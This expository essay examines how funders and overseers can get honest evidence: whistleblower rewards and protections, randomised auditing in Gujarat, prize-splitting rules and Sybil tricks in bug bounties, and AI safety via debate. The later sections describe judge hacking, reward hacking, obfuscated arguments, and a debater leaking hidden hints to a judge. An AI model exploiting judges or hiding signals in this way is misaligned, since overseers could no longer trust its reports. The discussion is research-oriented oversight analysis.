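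Large awards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The agency can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people that year.

None of these figures measures how much fraud would have stayed hidden without the awards, since some recipients would have come forward anyway. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center and campaigns for larger awards, told Wang's publication that the deterrent effect of large awards is "fully documented", but the article cites no study. The individual cases are more persuasive. In one, the SEC opened an investigation into an ongoing fraud because of a tip that earned the whistleblower about $2m.

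### Insiders at AI companies

An employee who thinks her company's AI system is dangerous may have nothing to report to the SEC if the danger involves no breach of securities law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised a similar problem in an open letter in June 2024. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

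Their employers could also buy silence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing put nearly $2m of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A funder who wanted Kokotajlo's honest opinion would have had to compete with that $2m, which is forty times the foundation's prize.

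California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers. But late amendments narrowed the group it covers and weakened their safeguards, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law may help insiders more by requiring companies to report safety incidents. If a company breaks the law by not reporting an incident, an employee who reveals this is reporting an illegal act, and ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who do that. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on reporting safety incidents, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

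There is no equivalent federal law yet. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and it went to a committee. It would forbid employers to punish people for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations, but it wouldn't pay them a share of any penalty, whereas the SEC does pay its whistleblowers a share. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass such proposals in August 2026. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

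Even good protection against retaliation depends on proving why an employer fired somebody. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

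Outsiders can't tell who is right. But the three also wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement, which could be true whoever is right. An employee who isn't sure which conversations could get her fired will probably have fewer of them. A decision maker who depends on such people should get written permission for them to speak before asking them anything.

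### Auditors who don't depend on the audited

A decision maker can also send in an outsider, but outsiders have reasons to keep quiet too if the organisation they inspect chooses and pays them. The best evidence on how to change this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

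Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and send a report to the regulator. The factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Many auditors were apparently selling a clean report without taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half for a new auditing system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900, from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half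 received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but when engineers repeated the measurements, only 41% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%.

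Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories they audited under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

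The experiment introduced the first three parts together, so it can't show which of them mattered. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The parts also support one another. A central pool would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

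About three in ten factories submitted no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that. Some had closed or weren't really eligible, but others chose to risk the penalty.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national rules on environmental audits now require it too, as Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains.

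### Terms that make silence costly

The foundation has more power over B's managers than over a stranger with a critique, because the managers want its $10m. It can make *rights of access* a condition of the grant, so that its reviewers can see B's raw data and code and talk to B's staff. The condition should also require B to release current and former staff from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them answering. The foundation should ask for all this before it pays, because it will have much less to bargain with afterwards.

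Access doesn't help the foundation find a survey it has never heard of, but it can require B to *register* each test before running it, with the start date, the measurements planned and a deadline for the results. Registration removes the excuse in Dye's model because everyone knows that the result exists, so silence after the deadline looks as bad as Grossman and Milgrom supposed. Registration also makes it harder for B to stop a test early when the numbers look good. B could still run an unregistered test in private and register a second one only if the first went well. The foundation can discourage this by giving little weight to favorable results from small tests that B could easily have rehearsed.

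Critics need a reason to report that they looked and found nothing. In Zou's model, the buyer should pay nothing for an empty search because she can't tell it from no search at all. But if the critic follows a registered plan and hands over his working, she can tell the difference at least some of the time. The foundation could pay him $3,000 for completing the plan, whatever he finds, and add a bonus for a confirmed fault.

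The foundation would then have to check for invented null results. Suppose that faking one saves the critic $2,500 of work, and that the foundation repeats one search in five, the rate of rechecking in Gujarat. Being caught would have to cost him at least $12,500 to make faking unprofitable. That is more than four times his fee, so the foundation would need to hold a deposit or offer enough future work that he would fear losing it, as auditors in Gujarat could lose their licence.

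Finally, the foundation can publish a rule for how it will interpret unreported results. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting when they had to decide this for themselves, and a rule settles the question before anyone comes to favour a particular programme. For example, the foundation might count any missing result from a registered test as zero. If B ran a trial in 12 districts and reports only 8, with an average of 1.5 units of good per dollar, the foundation treats the average as 1.0. That puts B no higher than A, which gives B's managers a reason to report the other four results.

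A flood may really have destroyed the records in those four districts, so the rule should allow for an explanation that a third party can confirm. The foundation also has to apply the rule even to programmes it likes, because if it makes an exception for one, other managers will expect the same. And the rule works only for people who are known to hold evidence, since nobody can tell which strangers had evidence and didn't claim a bounty.

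## Dividing the reward among contributors

Even when everyone discloses what they know, sometimes no single person changes the judge's mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a programme doesn't work, and will stop funding it if that chance reaches 45%. She offers $50,000 for evidence that changes her decision. Ana sends in a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, a 33% chance. Ben then sends in an unrelated finding of the same strength. The odds rise to 4:4, a 50% chance, and the judge stops the funding.

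If the judge pays whoever takes her past 45%, Ben gets $50,000 and Ana gets nothing, although Ben's finding alone would have left the judge at 33%. If Ben had written first, Ana would have received the full $50,000.

Paying by the percentage point would give Ana about $22,200 for moving the judge 13 points and Ben about $27,800 for moving the judge 17, even though Ben's evidence is no stronger than Ana's. Ben earns more only because the same evidence moves a credence further when the credence starts nearer 50%. Paying by the change in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, removes this effect. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to their logarithm, and Ana and Ben each doubled the odds, so they get $25,000 each.

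### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general way to divide what a group achieves together. You imagine the contributors arriving in every possible order, note how much each one adds on arrival, and take the average:

Shapley share = average over all orders of (value with the contributor and everyone before them − value with only those before them)

Here the value is $50,000 if the judge changes her decision and zero if she doesn't. Ana and Ben can arrive in two orders, and whoever arrives second adds the whole $50,000. Averaged over the two orders, each adds $25,000, so each gets half.

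Suppose Carla also has an independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 2, so that any two of the three findings are enough. In each of the six possible orders, the second person to arrive changes the decision. Each person comes second in two of the six, so each gets a third of the prize, or $16,667.

| Rule | Ana and Ben | Ana, Ben and Carla, in that order |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whoever crosses 45% | $0 and $50,000 | $0, $50,000 and $0 |
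| Pay by percentage points | $22,200 and $27,800 | $14,300, $17,900 and $17,900 |
| Pay by log-odds | $25,000 each | $16,667 each |
| Shapley value of the decision | $25,000 each | $16,667 each |
| Pay each person what the judge would lose without them | $50,000 each | $0 each |

The last rule in the table pays out twice the prize when there are two contributors and nothing when there are three. Shapley shares always add up to the prize, but they can still be poor value. If Carla writes after the judge has stopped the funding, she gets a third of the money for a finding that changes nothing. The judge should probably close the prize when she makes her decision.

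The log-odds rule and the Shapley value agree here only because the findings are equally strong. If Ana's finding had a likelihood ratio of 3 and Ben's had one of 1.5, the judge would still need both to reach 45%. The Shapley value would again give them half each, while the log-odds rule would give Ana 73%. Neither answer seems wrong, but the log-odds rule suits a few independent findings of clearly different strength, and the Shapley value suits findings that changed the decision only in combination.

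Shapley shares are also harder to work out. The judge has to say what she would have believed after reading Ben's entry but not Ana's, even though she has already read Ana's. With two entries, she could ask a colleague to read them in the opposite order and average the results. With 49 entries, the number GiveWell received, there are more than 500 trillion combinations of entries.

### Racing and waiting

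The rule for sharing credit also affects when people report. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call two pieces of information *substitutes* if each is worth less once the decision maker has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close, and neither is much use alone.

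The same findings can be complements or substitutes, depending on the decision. Ana's and Ben's findings are complements for a judge who acts at 45%, since neither alone changes the decision. They are substitutes for a judge who acts at 30%, because either one is enough to change it.

Suppose the judge pays whoever's report moves her past the threshold for acting. If that threshold is 45%, reporting first only helps the other person win, so Ana and Ben both wait until the deadline. If it is 30%, they race to report first and may skip checks they would otherwise have made.

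Chen and Waggoner prove a similar result for prediction markets that pay each trader for improving on the last forecast. Traders reveal their information as soon as they can if it consists of substitutes, in a strict sense that also covers partial disclosures, and hold it back as long as they can if it consists of complements. The proofs assume that traders can work out what others know from their forecasts.

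A random threshold makes the payment less lopsided. Chen and Waggoner discuss a model of question-and-answer forums in which the asker draws a threshold at random and rewards whoever takes her past it. If the judge drew a threshold at random between 20% and 50%, Ana would win 44% of the time and Ben 56%. These chances equal their shares under the percentage-point rule, and each would still rather go second.

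Chen and Waggoner show that a scoring rule can't always turn everyone's information into substitutes. A sponsor can more simply keep entries sealed until a common deadline and treat them as simultaneous. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) describes a similar proposal for financial markets, in which trades go through in frequent batches so that nobody has to be fastest. But entrants in a sealed contest can't build on one another's work. If Ben would have spotted his flaw only after reading Ana's entry, the sponsor won't learn of it from him.

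### Splitting a finding and entering twice

If the prize is divided by Shapley shares, Ben can get more than half of it by splitting his finding in two. Suppose he submits the parts under different names, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.41. Ana's finding and one of the parts raise the judge's probability to only 41%, so the judge needs all three entries to change her mind, and each earns a third. Ben collects two thirds of the prize for the same evidence.

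*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies this trick in votes where parties of different sizes try to reach a quota. The judge's problem has the same form, with log-odds in place of votes. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can multiply a player's share by at most 2n/(n + 1), where n is the original number of players. For two players the limit is 4/3, which is exactly Ben's gain. Splitting can also reduce a player's share. If the judge acted at 40%, Ana's finding together with either part of Ben's would be enough, and Ben's share would fall from a half to a third.

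Splitting a finding into several entries gains nothing under the log-odds rule, because the payments for the parts add up to the payment for the whole. Submitting the same finding twice is more dangerous. If the judge doesn't notice that two entries rest on the same evidence, she will count it twice and go from 20% to 50% when she should have stopped at 33%. She then pays Ben twice for a decision that his evidence doesn't justify.

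A contributor can earn more by submitting copies of the same evidence, even when the decision maker recognizes the copies. Suppose Ana and Ben have found the same error, and it is enough to change the decision. The Shapley value gives them half the reward each, but if Ben submits the error twice, there are three equivalent entries and he collects two thirds. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, show that the Shapley value generally has this weakness when contributions are substitutes.

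Unlike the Shapley value, the *Banzhaf value* averages a contributor's effect over every possible set of other contributors, regardless of order. It would give each of the three entries a quarter of the prize. Ben would gain nothing by copying, but Ana's share would fall from a half to a quarter, and the remaining quarter would go unpaid.

### Paying the first reporter or every reporter

Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a bug, which avoids these problems because a copy earns nothing. This rule suits faults that a judge can confirm from a single report, especially when delay is dangerous, but it is hard on people who come second. Google's *Duplicates*, a page for security researchers, acknowledges that people can lose weeks of work this way, and that one person was beaten by seconds.

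The buyer also has to decide when two reports describe the same fault. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, a guide from a company that runs bounties, recommends asking whether fixing one would remove the need to fix the other. Ten similar security holes in different parts of a program usually need ten fixes and earn ten rewards. But if fifty pages lack the same protection, one change may fix them all, in which case they earn one reward. Similarly, a wrong exchange rate that feeds thirty cells of a spreadsheet is one error, even if someone reports each cell separately.

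HackerOne recommends paying the full bounty for the first few distinct reports, typically three, of a fault that recurs throughout a system, because together they establish the pattern. Later reports get the full bounty only if they add something important to the fix.

Code4rena, which runs contests to find faults in blockchain software, pays everyone who finds the same fault. Under the formula in Code4rena's *Awarding*, each of n people who find a high-risk fault gets this many shares of the prize pool, before bonuses:

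10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

Code4rena gives 10 shares to the only finder of a fault, 4.25 each to two finders and 2.41 each to three. The total shrinks with every extra report, which is meant to discourage people from entering under several names. In one of Code4rena's sample results, the only finder of a fault earns about $4,800, while someone who reported a fault along with 18 others earns about $17. This is harsh but sensible, because the buyer would still have learned of the second fault if any one of those 19 people had not reported it.

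The formula doesn't fully prevent cheating. Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, noticed that entering the same fault twice can pay if somebody else has also found it. Under the current formula, if two people find a fault and one enters it twice, the cheat gets 4.82 shares instead of 4.25, and the honest finder's reward drops from 4.25 shares to 2.41. But if the cheat is the only finder, entering twice earns 8.5 shares instead of 10. If there is at most one other finder, cheating pays only when the cheat is at least 73% sure that the other finder exists.

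Judges can accidentally reveal that information if they mark reports as duplicates before the contest closes, so they should wait until then. HackenProof, which uses a similar formula with 0.9 in place of 0.85, tells researchers that extra accounts won't earn them more money, but this is true only of faults that nobody else has found.

The factor would have to be one half to make a second entry unprofitable no matter how many others have found the fault. Three honest finders would then get 0.83 shares each instead of 2.41. Checking identities is probably better than cutting honest finders' rewards this much. Shared rewards suit a timed search in which the buyer wants many people to examine the same material and can check who they are.

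### Leaving the split to the judge

Formulas are less useful for long arguments that overlap. Beckstead's terms for the Future Fund's prize let the fund give partial credit to separate entries that together met a prize condition, so it could have paid both Ana and Ben. It could also pay intermediate prizes for intermediate shifts in its views. Coauthors would share a prize equally unless they asked for a different split. If two entries each justified one of the largest prizes, the more convincing one would win the prize, and they would split it if they tied. The fund never got to apply these terms.

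A judge with this discretion can treat Ben's two half-findings as one. But she may remember the essay that tipped her over the threshold and forget the one that brought her close to it. Writing down her credence and her reasons after each entry would help her remember both. She could also promise equal shares to every entry she cites in explaining her decision, unless she publishes a reason for dividing the reward differently. Without such a promise, entrants have little idea what a joint contribution will earn.

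### Paying for work nobody commissioned

The Future Fund accepted only work published after it announced the prize. This saved it from paying for arguments it could already read for free, but it also rewarded critics for delaying publication. A critic could win up to $1.5m for an unpublished essay, but nothing for the same essay if it had come out a month before the announcement. If funders announce prizes often, critics will learn to withhold their work until the next one.

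Paying after the fact removes some of that incentive. GiveWell's award for the deworming critique was as large as a first prize, and it was partly for inspiring the contest, a contribution that no contest rules would have covered. A funder that waits can also credit someone like Ana, whose finding had no visible effect until Ben's arrived.

Retroactive payment motivates new work only if critics expect it. If a critic thinks she has a one in five chance of receiving $20,000, that chance is worth $4,000 to her, which equals 80 hours of work at $50 an hour. A funder could make payment more credible by setting aside a fixed sum each year for past work and explaining every award. Retroactive payment suits criticism that the funder couldn't have known to ask for, but it is a poor way to get a particular spreadsheet checked by a deadline.

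### Faults the decision maker already knew about

Entrants who report a fault the judge already knows about earn nothing under most of these rules, because their reports don't change her credence. But she may not have fixed the fault yet, and GiveWell said after its contest that entries about known problems could help it decide which changes to make first.

Suppose a known error in a funder's model reduces the good its grants do by $20,000 a month, and an entry prompts the funder to correct it three months sooner. The entry is worth $60,000, even though the funder learned nothing new about the programme. Bugcrowd's advice to pay for any report that leads to a change would arguably cover this case. But the funder will seldom know how long it would otherwise have waited, so a small flat payment, like the $500 GiveWell gave to every qualifying entry, is probably the best it can do.

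A judge can also avoid paying for a fault by claiming she already knew about it, and entrants cannot check. She can prevent suspicion by publishing a dated list of known faults before the contest opens, which also saves entrants from rediscovering them. If the list would help attackers, as a list of security holes would, she can instead leave a sealed copy with a third party and open it only when someone disputes a decision.

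## Rewarding AI systems for winning debates

An AI model trained on human approval, as in RLHF, gains by misleading people who can't check its answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the model an opponent. In a *debate*, two copies of a model argue for different answers, taking turns to make short statements. A human judge decides which copy told her the most true and useful things, and one copy's gain is the other's loss. This is the advocate design again, with the judge's verdict as the training reward instead of a bonus.

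The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting, and they ran a small one. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two opposed programs debated by revealing pixels to it. The programs could withhold pixels but not fake them, so the judge had verifiable evidence, which most arguments don't provide.

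### How training differs from paying a person

Losing a debate changes a model slightly, because training adjusts it towards whatever won, whereas a critic who loses GiveWell's contest keeps the same abilities and opinions. After enough debates, one judge's strengths and weaknesses will have shaped how the model debates.

Training also allows many more attempts than a contest does. Suppose a model uses a certain misleading phrase in one debate out of a thousand. In a contest with 49 entries, probably nobody would use it. Over 100,000 training debates, the model would use it about a hundred times, and if it usually won, training would make it more common. Researchers use the term *judge hacking* for winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors rather than by being right.

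A model may learn to persuade an AI judge more easily than it learns to answer correctly, because a trick that works on the judge for one question tends to work for others. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems with rewards from either an AI judge or an answer key. With the answer key, the model received noticeably less reward on new problems than on the ones it had trained on. With the judge, the gap was much smaller. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors from problem to problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

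### Checking one step of a long argument

In Christiano's example, two debaters disagree about how many trees there are in North America. They could repeatedly halve the area in dispute until it is a single hill, and a judge could then catch a lie about the total by counting the trees there. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to explain why short debates can settle very large questions.

Suppose one debater, the proposer, states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion), and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too. The opponent says which half, the proposer splits that half again, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the halves add up in each round and then test whether the final number is prime.

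Computer scientists can describe how much debate expands the range of questions a judge can settle. Suppose the judge is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can check answers to problems in the class *NP*, where a right answer comes with a proof short enough to check. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

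Perfect play is hard. The opponent in the prime-counting debate must know every time which half's count is wrong. That may require counting all the primes in that half.

### False arguments that nobody can refute

A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Suppose the proposer defends programme B's evidence with 100 claims about the study's code, one of which is false. Each claim would take a month to check. The opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but if it challenges a claim at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The proposer may not know where the flaw is either.

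Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments. When the opponent fails to find a flaw in a complicated argument, the judge has no good rule for picking a winner, because always siding with the proposer would mean accepting false claims, and always siding with the opponent would mean rejecting true claims that need complicated arguments.

One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. This loses most of the benefit of debate, which was that nobody had to write out the whole argument.

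*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job. A *prover* breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. Its opponent, the *estimator*, gives each claim a probability of being true, rather than having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

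In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. Those probabilities are consistent with exactly one claim being false, so they don't support a conclusion that requires all 100 to be true. To defend the conclusion, the prover must find an estimate that is clearly wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is.

But a prover with 100 true claims could face the same estimates. Each is only one percentage point too low, which is hardly worth disputing, so the honest prover may lose as well. The proof that honest provers win therefore covers only *stable* arguments, those whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the individual claims. An argument that needs only 60 of its 100 claims to hold would be much safer. The protocol rejects a true conclusion if the prover can't find a stable argument for it.

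Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, even without stability, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover using not much more computation than the prover uses. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator may need a different strategy for each prover. The question also has to break down into claims simple enough for a human to judge correctly.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others, but the proof needed the probability of each claim on its own. Three researchers who later joined as coauthors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version came out in July 2026.

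### Letting the critic object to delicate arguments

Some of the same researchers have since found a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The proposer gives a list of claims, and a critic can either challenge a claim or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses.

Suppose both sides agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The proposer says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, no more than 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the proposer had said that only 50 papers supported the assumption, a single false claim could have overturned the result. The critic might then have had to check all 50, whereas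 under the new rules it would object instead.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. It is about 4 when two thirds of the papers support the conclusion, matching the critic's one in four chance. If each claim rests on further claims, through d levels, the critic's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least

1 ÷ ρᵈ

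With three levels and ρ = 4, the critic has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a dishonest proposer in a single debate. Repeating the debate 293 times would raise that chance to 99%, and the judge would assess 293 simple claims. If each claim above the bottom level rests on 99 others, the whole argument contains about 970,000 claims at the bottom level.

The guarantee now applies to each question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. That should make training easier, because neither debater has to keep adapting to the other to stay honest. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer checks unless it uses knowledge of how human judgments work. But the new protocol covers only the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate.

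Both proofs also assume that the judge is right about the simple claims at the bottom, and a debater can exploit any exceptions. Suppose she misjudges 1% of 970,000 simple claims, or 9,700. If debaters picked claims at random, she would be wrong 1% of the time, but a dishonest critic that can predict her errors needs to steer the debate to only one of them.

### Choosing which truths the judge hears

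A judge who always reaches the right verdict can still be misled about something else. Suppose a debater has ten accurate arguments that programme B's evidence is unsound, and any three would win. The debater could choose the three that also make an unrelated programme look bad. The foundation would be right to drop B, but it would also think less of the other programme, which nobody had debated.

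*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom in a protocol where one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that look wrong. The judge can only estimate the true probabilities from samples, so she has to tolerate small errors.

For example, suppose the true chance of an event is 50% and the judge would overlook an error of one percentage point. The debater can report 51% to hint at one answer to some other question, or 49% to hint at the opposite. Under the protocol, each report sets the odds of a random draw that goes into the transcript. One draw reveals almost nothing, but someone who counted 10,000 such draws could tell which answer the debater was hinting at about 98% of the time.

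In general, the amount of leaked information grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the bias. Holland and colleagues partly close the gap by checking for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds. This check adds to the judge's work and still leaves some room for hints. Their result concerns what the rules permit, and a model would give such hints only if it had some other aim.

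### Testing debate without training

In most experiments, researchers instruct existing models to argue rather than training them to win. They then measure whether the judge gets more questions right, usually in comparison with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer.

Khan and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judge couldn't. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on tasks where the judge could see the same material as the debaters. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't look up.

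*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem and defended it. In the debate version, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
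|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. With simpler instructions, the first gain was 7.3 points.

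In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critics in these pairs were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges. Those judges also checked far less once a critic had responded, and summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony.

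Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a decision maker could cheaply run the same test before paying for a debate. She could give the critic and the judge some questions with known answers to see whether the critic does better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique provided almost all the benefit, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

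Their critic never had to defend a position it thought was wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of a second opinion than about a contest between advocates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did assign sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and used both human and AI judges.

In the experiment, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. People in the debate group then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

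The debate group started below 50%, so people would also have improved by dropping their first answer and tossing a coin. On its own, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, because the percentages imply that the group had only about 90 people. Another group read the debates before discussing them, and when Carro and colleagues pooled the two, 61.3% of answers were right, which is more convincing. People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so a decision maker might do well to act only on confident verdicts.

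AI judges showed no such pattern. These are the results for some of the models that Carro and colleagues tested without first instructing them to hold a particular belief:

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

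Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were too large to be explained by chance. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could add little. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start from a true belief half the time and a false one otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't improve. These results are hard to interpret because models instructed this way may have been following their instructions rather than revising their beliefs.

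Debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debaters to learn from them, and Gemma-3-4B too weak to follow them. But the human judges gained the most, even though they were presumably further from the debaters than most of the AI judges were. Carro and colleagues didn't directly vary the gap between judge and debaters, and people differ from models in many other ways.

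### Juries

A jury could make judge hacking harder. If a trick fools each of five judges 30% of the time, and they err independently, it fools a majority only 16% of the time. But if all five are copies of one model, it may fool all of them or none, which would keep the figure near 30%.

Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Diverse juries might reduce this danger, according to the paper, but shared biases among jurors would undo the benefit.

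AI jurors seem to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries made up of copies of the same model. On one benchmark, the correlation between the errors of Qwen3 jurors was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means they always erred together. For the smallest of these models, going from one juror to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different companies didn't make the errors independent, at least when every juror got the same instructions.

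Carro and colleagues got their best results with people by combining individual answers into group votes and giving confident voters more weight. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of that gain came from the debate, since individual answers in the same data reached 61.3% accuracy. Letting people talk to one another afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion could make AI panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. When they didn't have to agree, an outnumbered judge gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one only 18%.

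Mixed panels of seven different models reversed that pattern, with discussion raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The models in these panels were also told to take on different personas, so the improvement may not have come from the choice of models. Carro and colleagues didn't try voting with mixed panels or train any debaters to fool the jury.

### Training models to win

The experiments on training come closest to the original proposal. Kenton and colleagues used competition maths because an answer key would show when the judge was wrong. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution and another criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. Training left this judge unchanged and rewarded the proposer with the share of votes for its solution and the critic with the remaining share.

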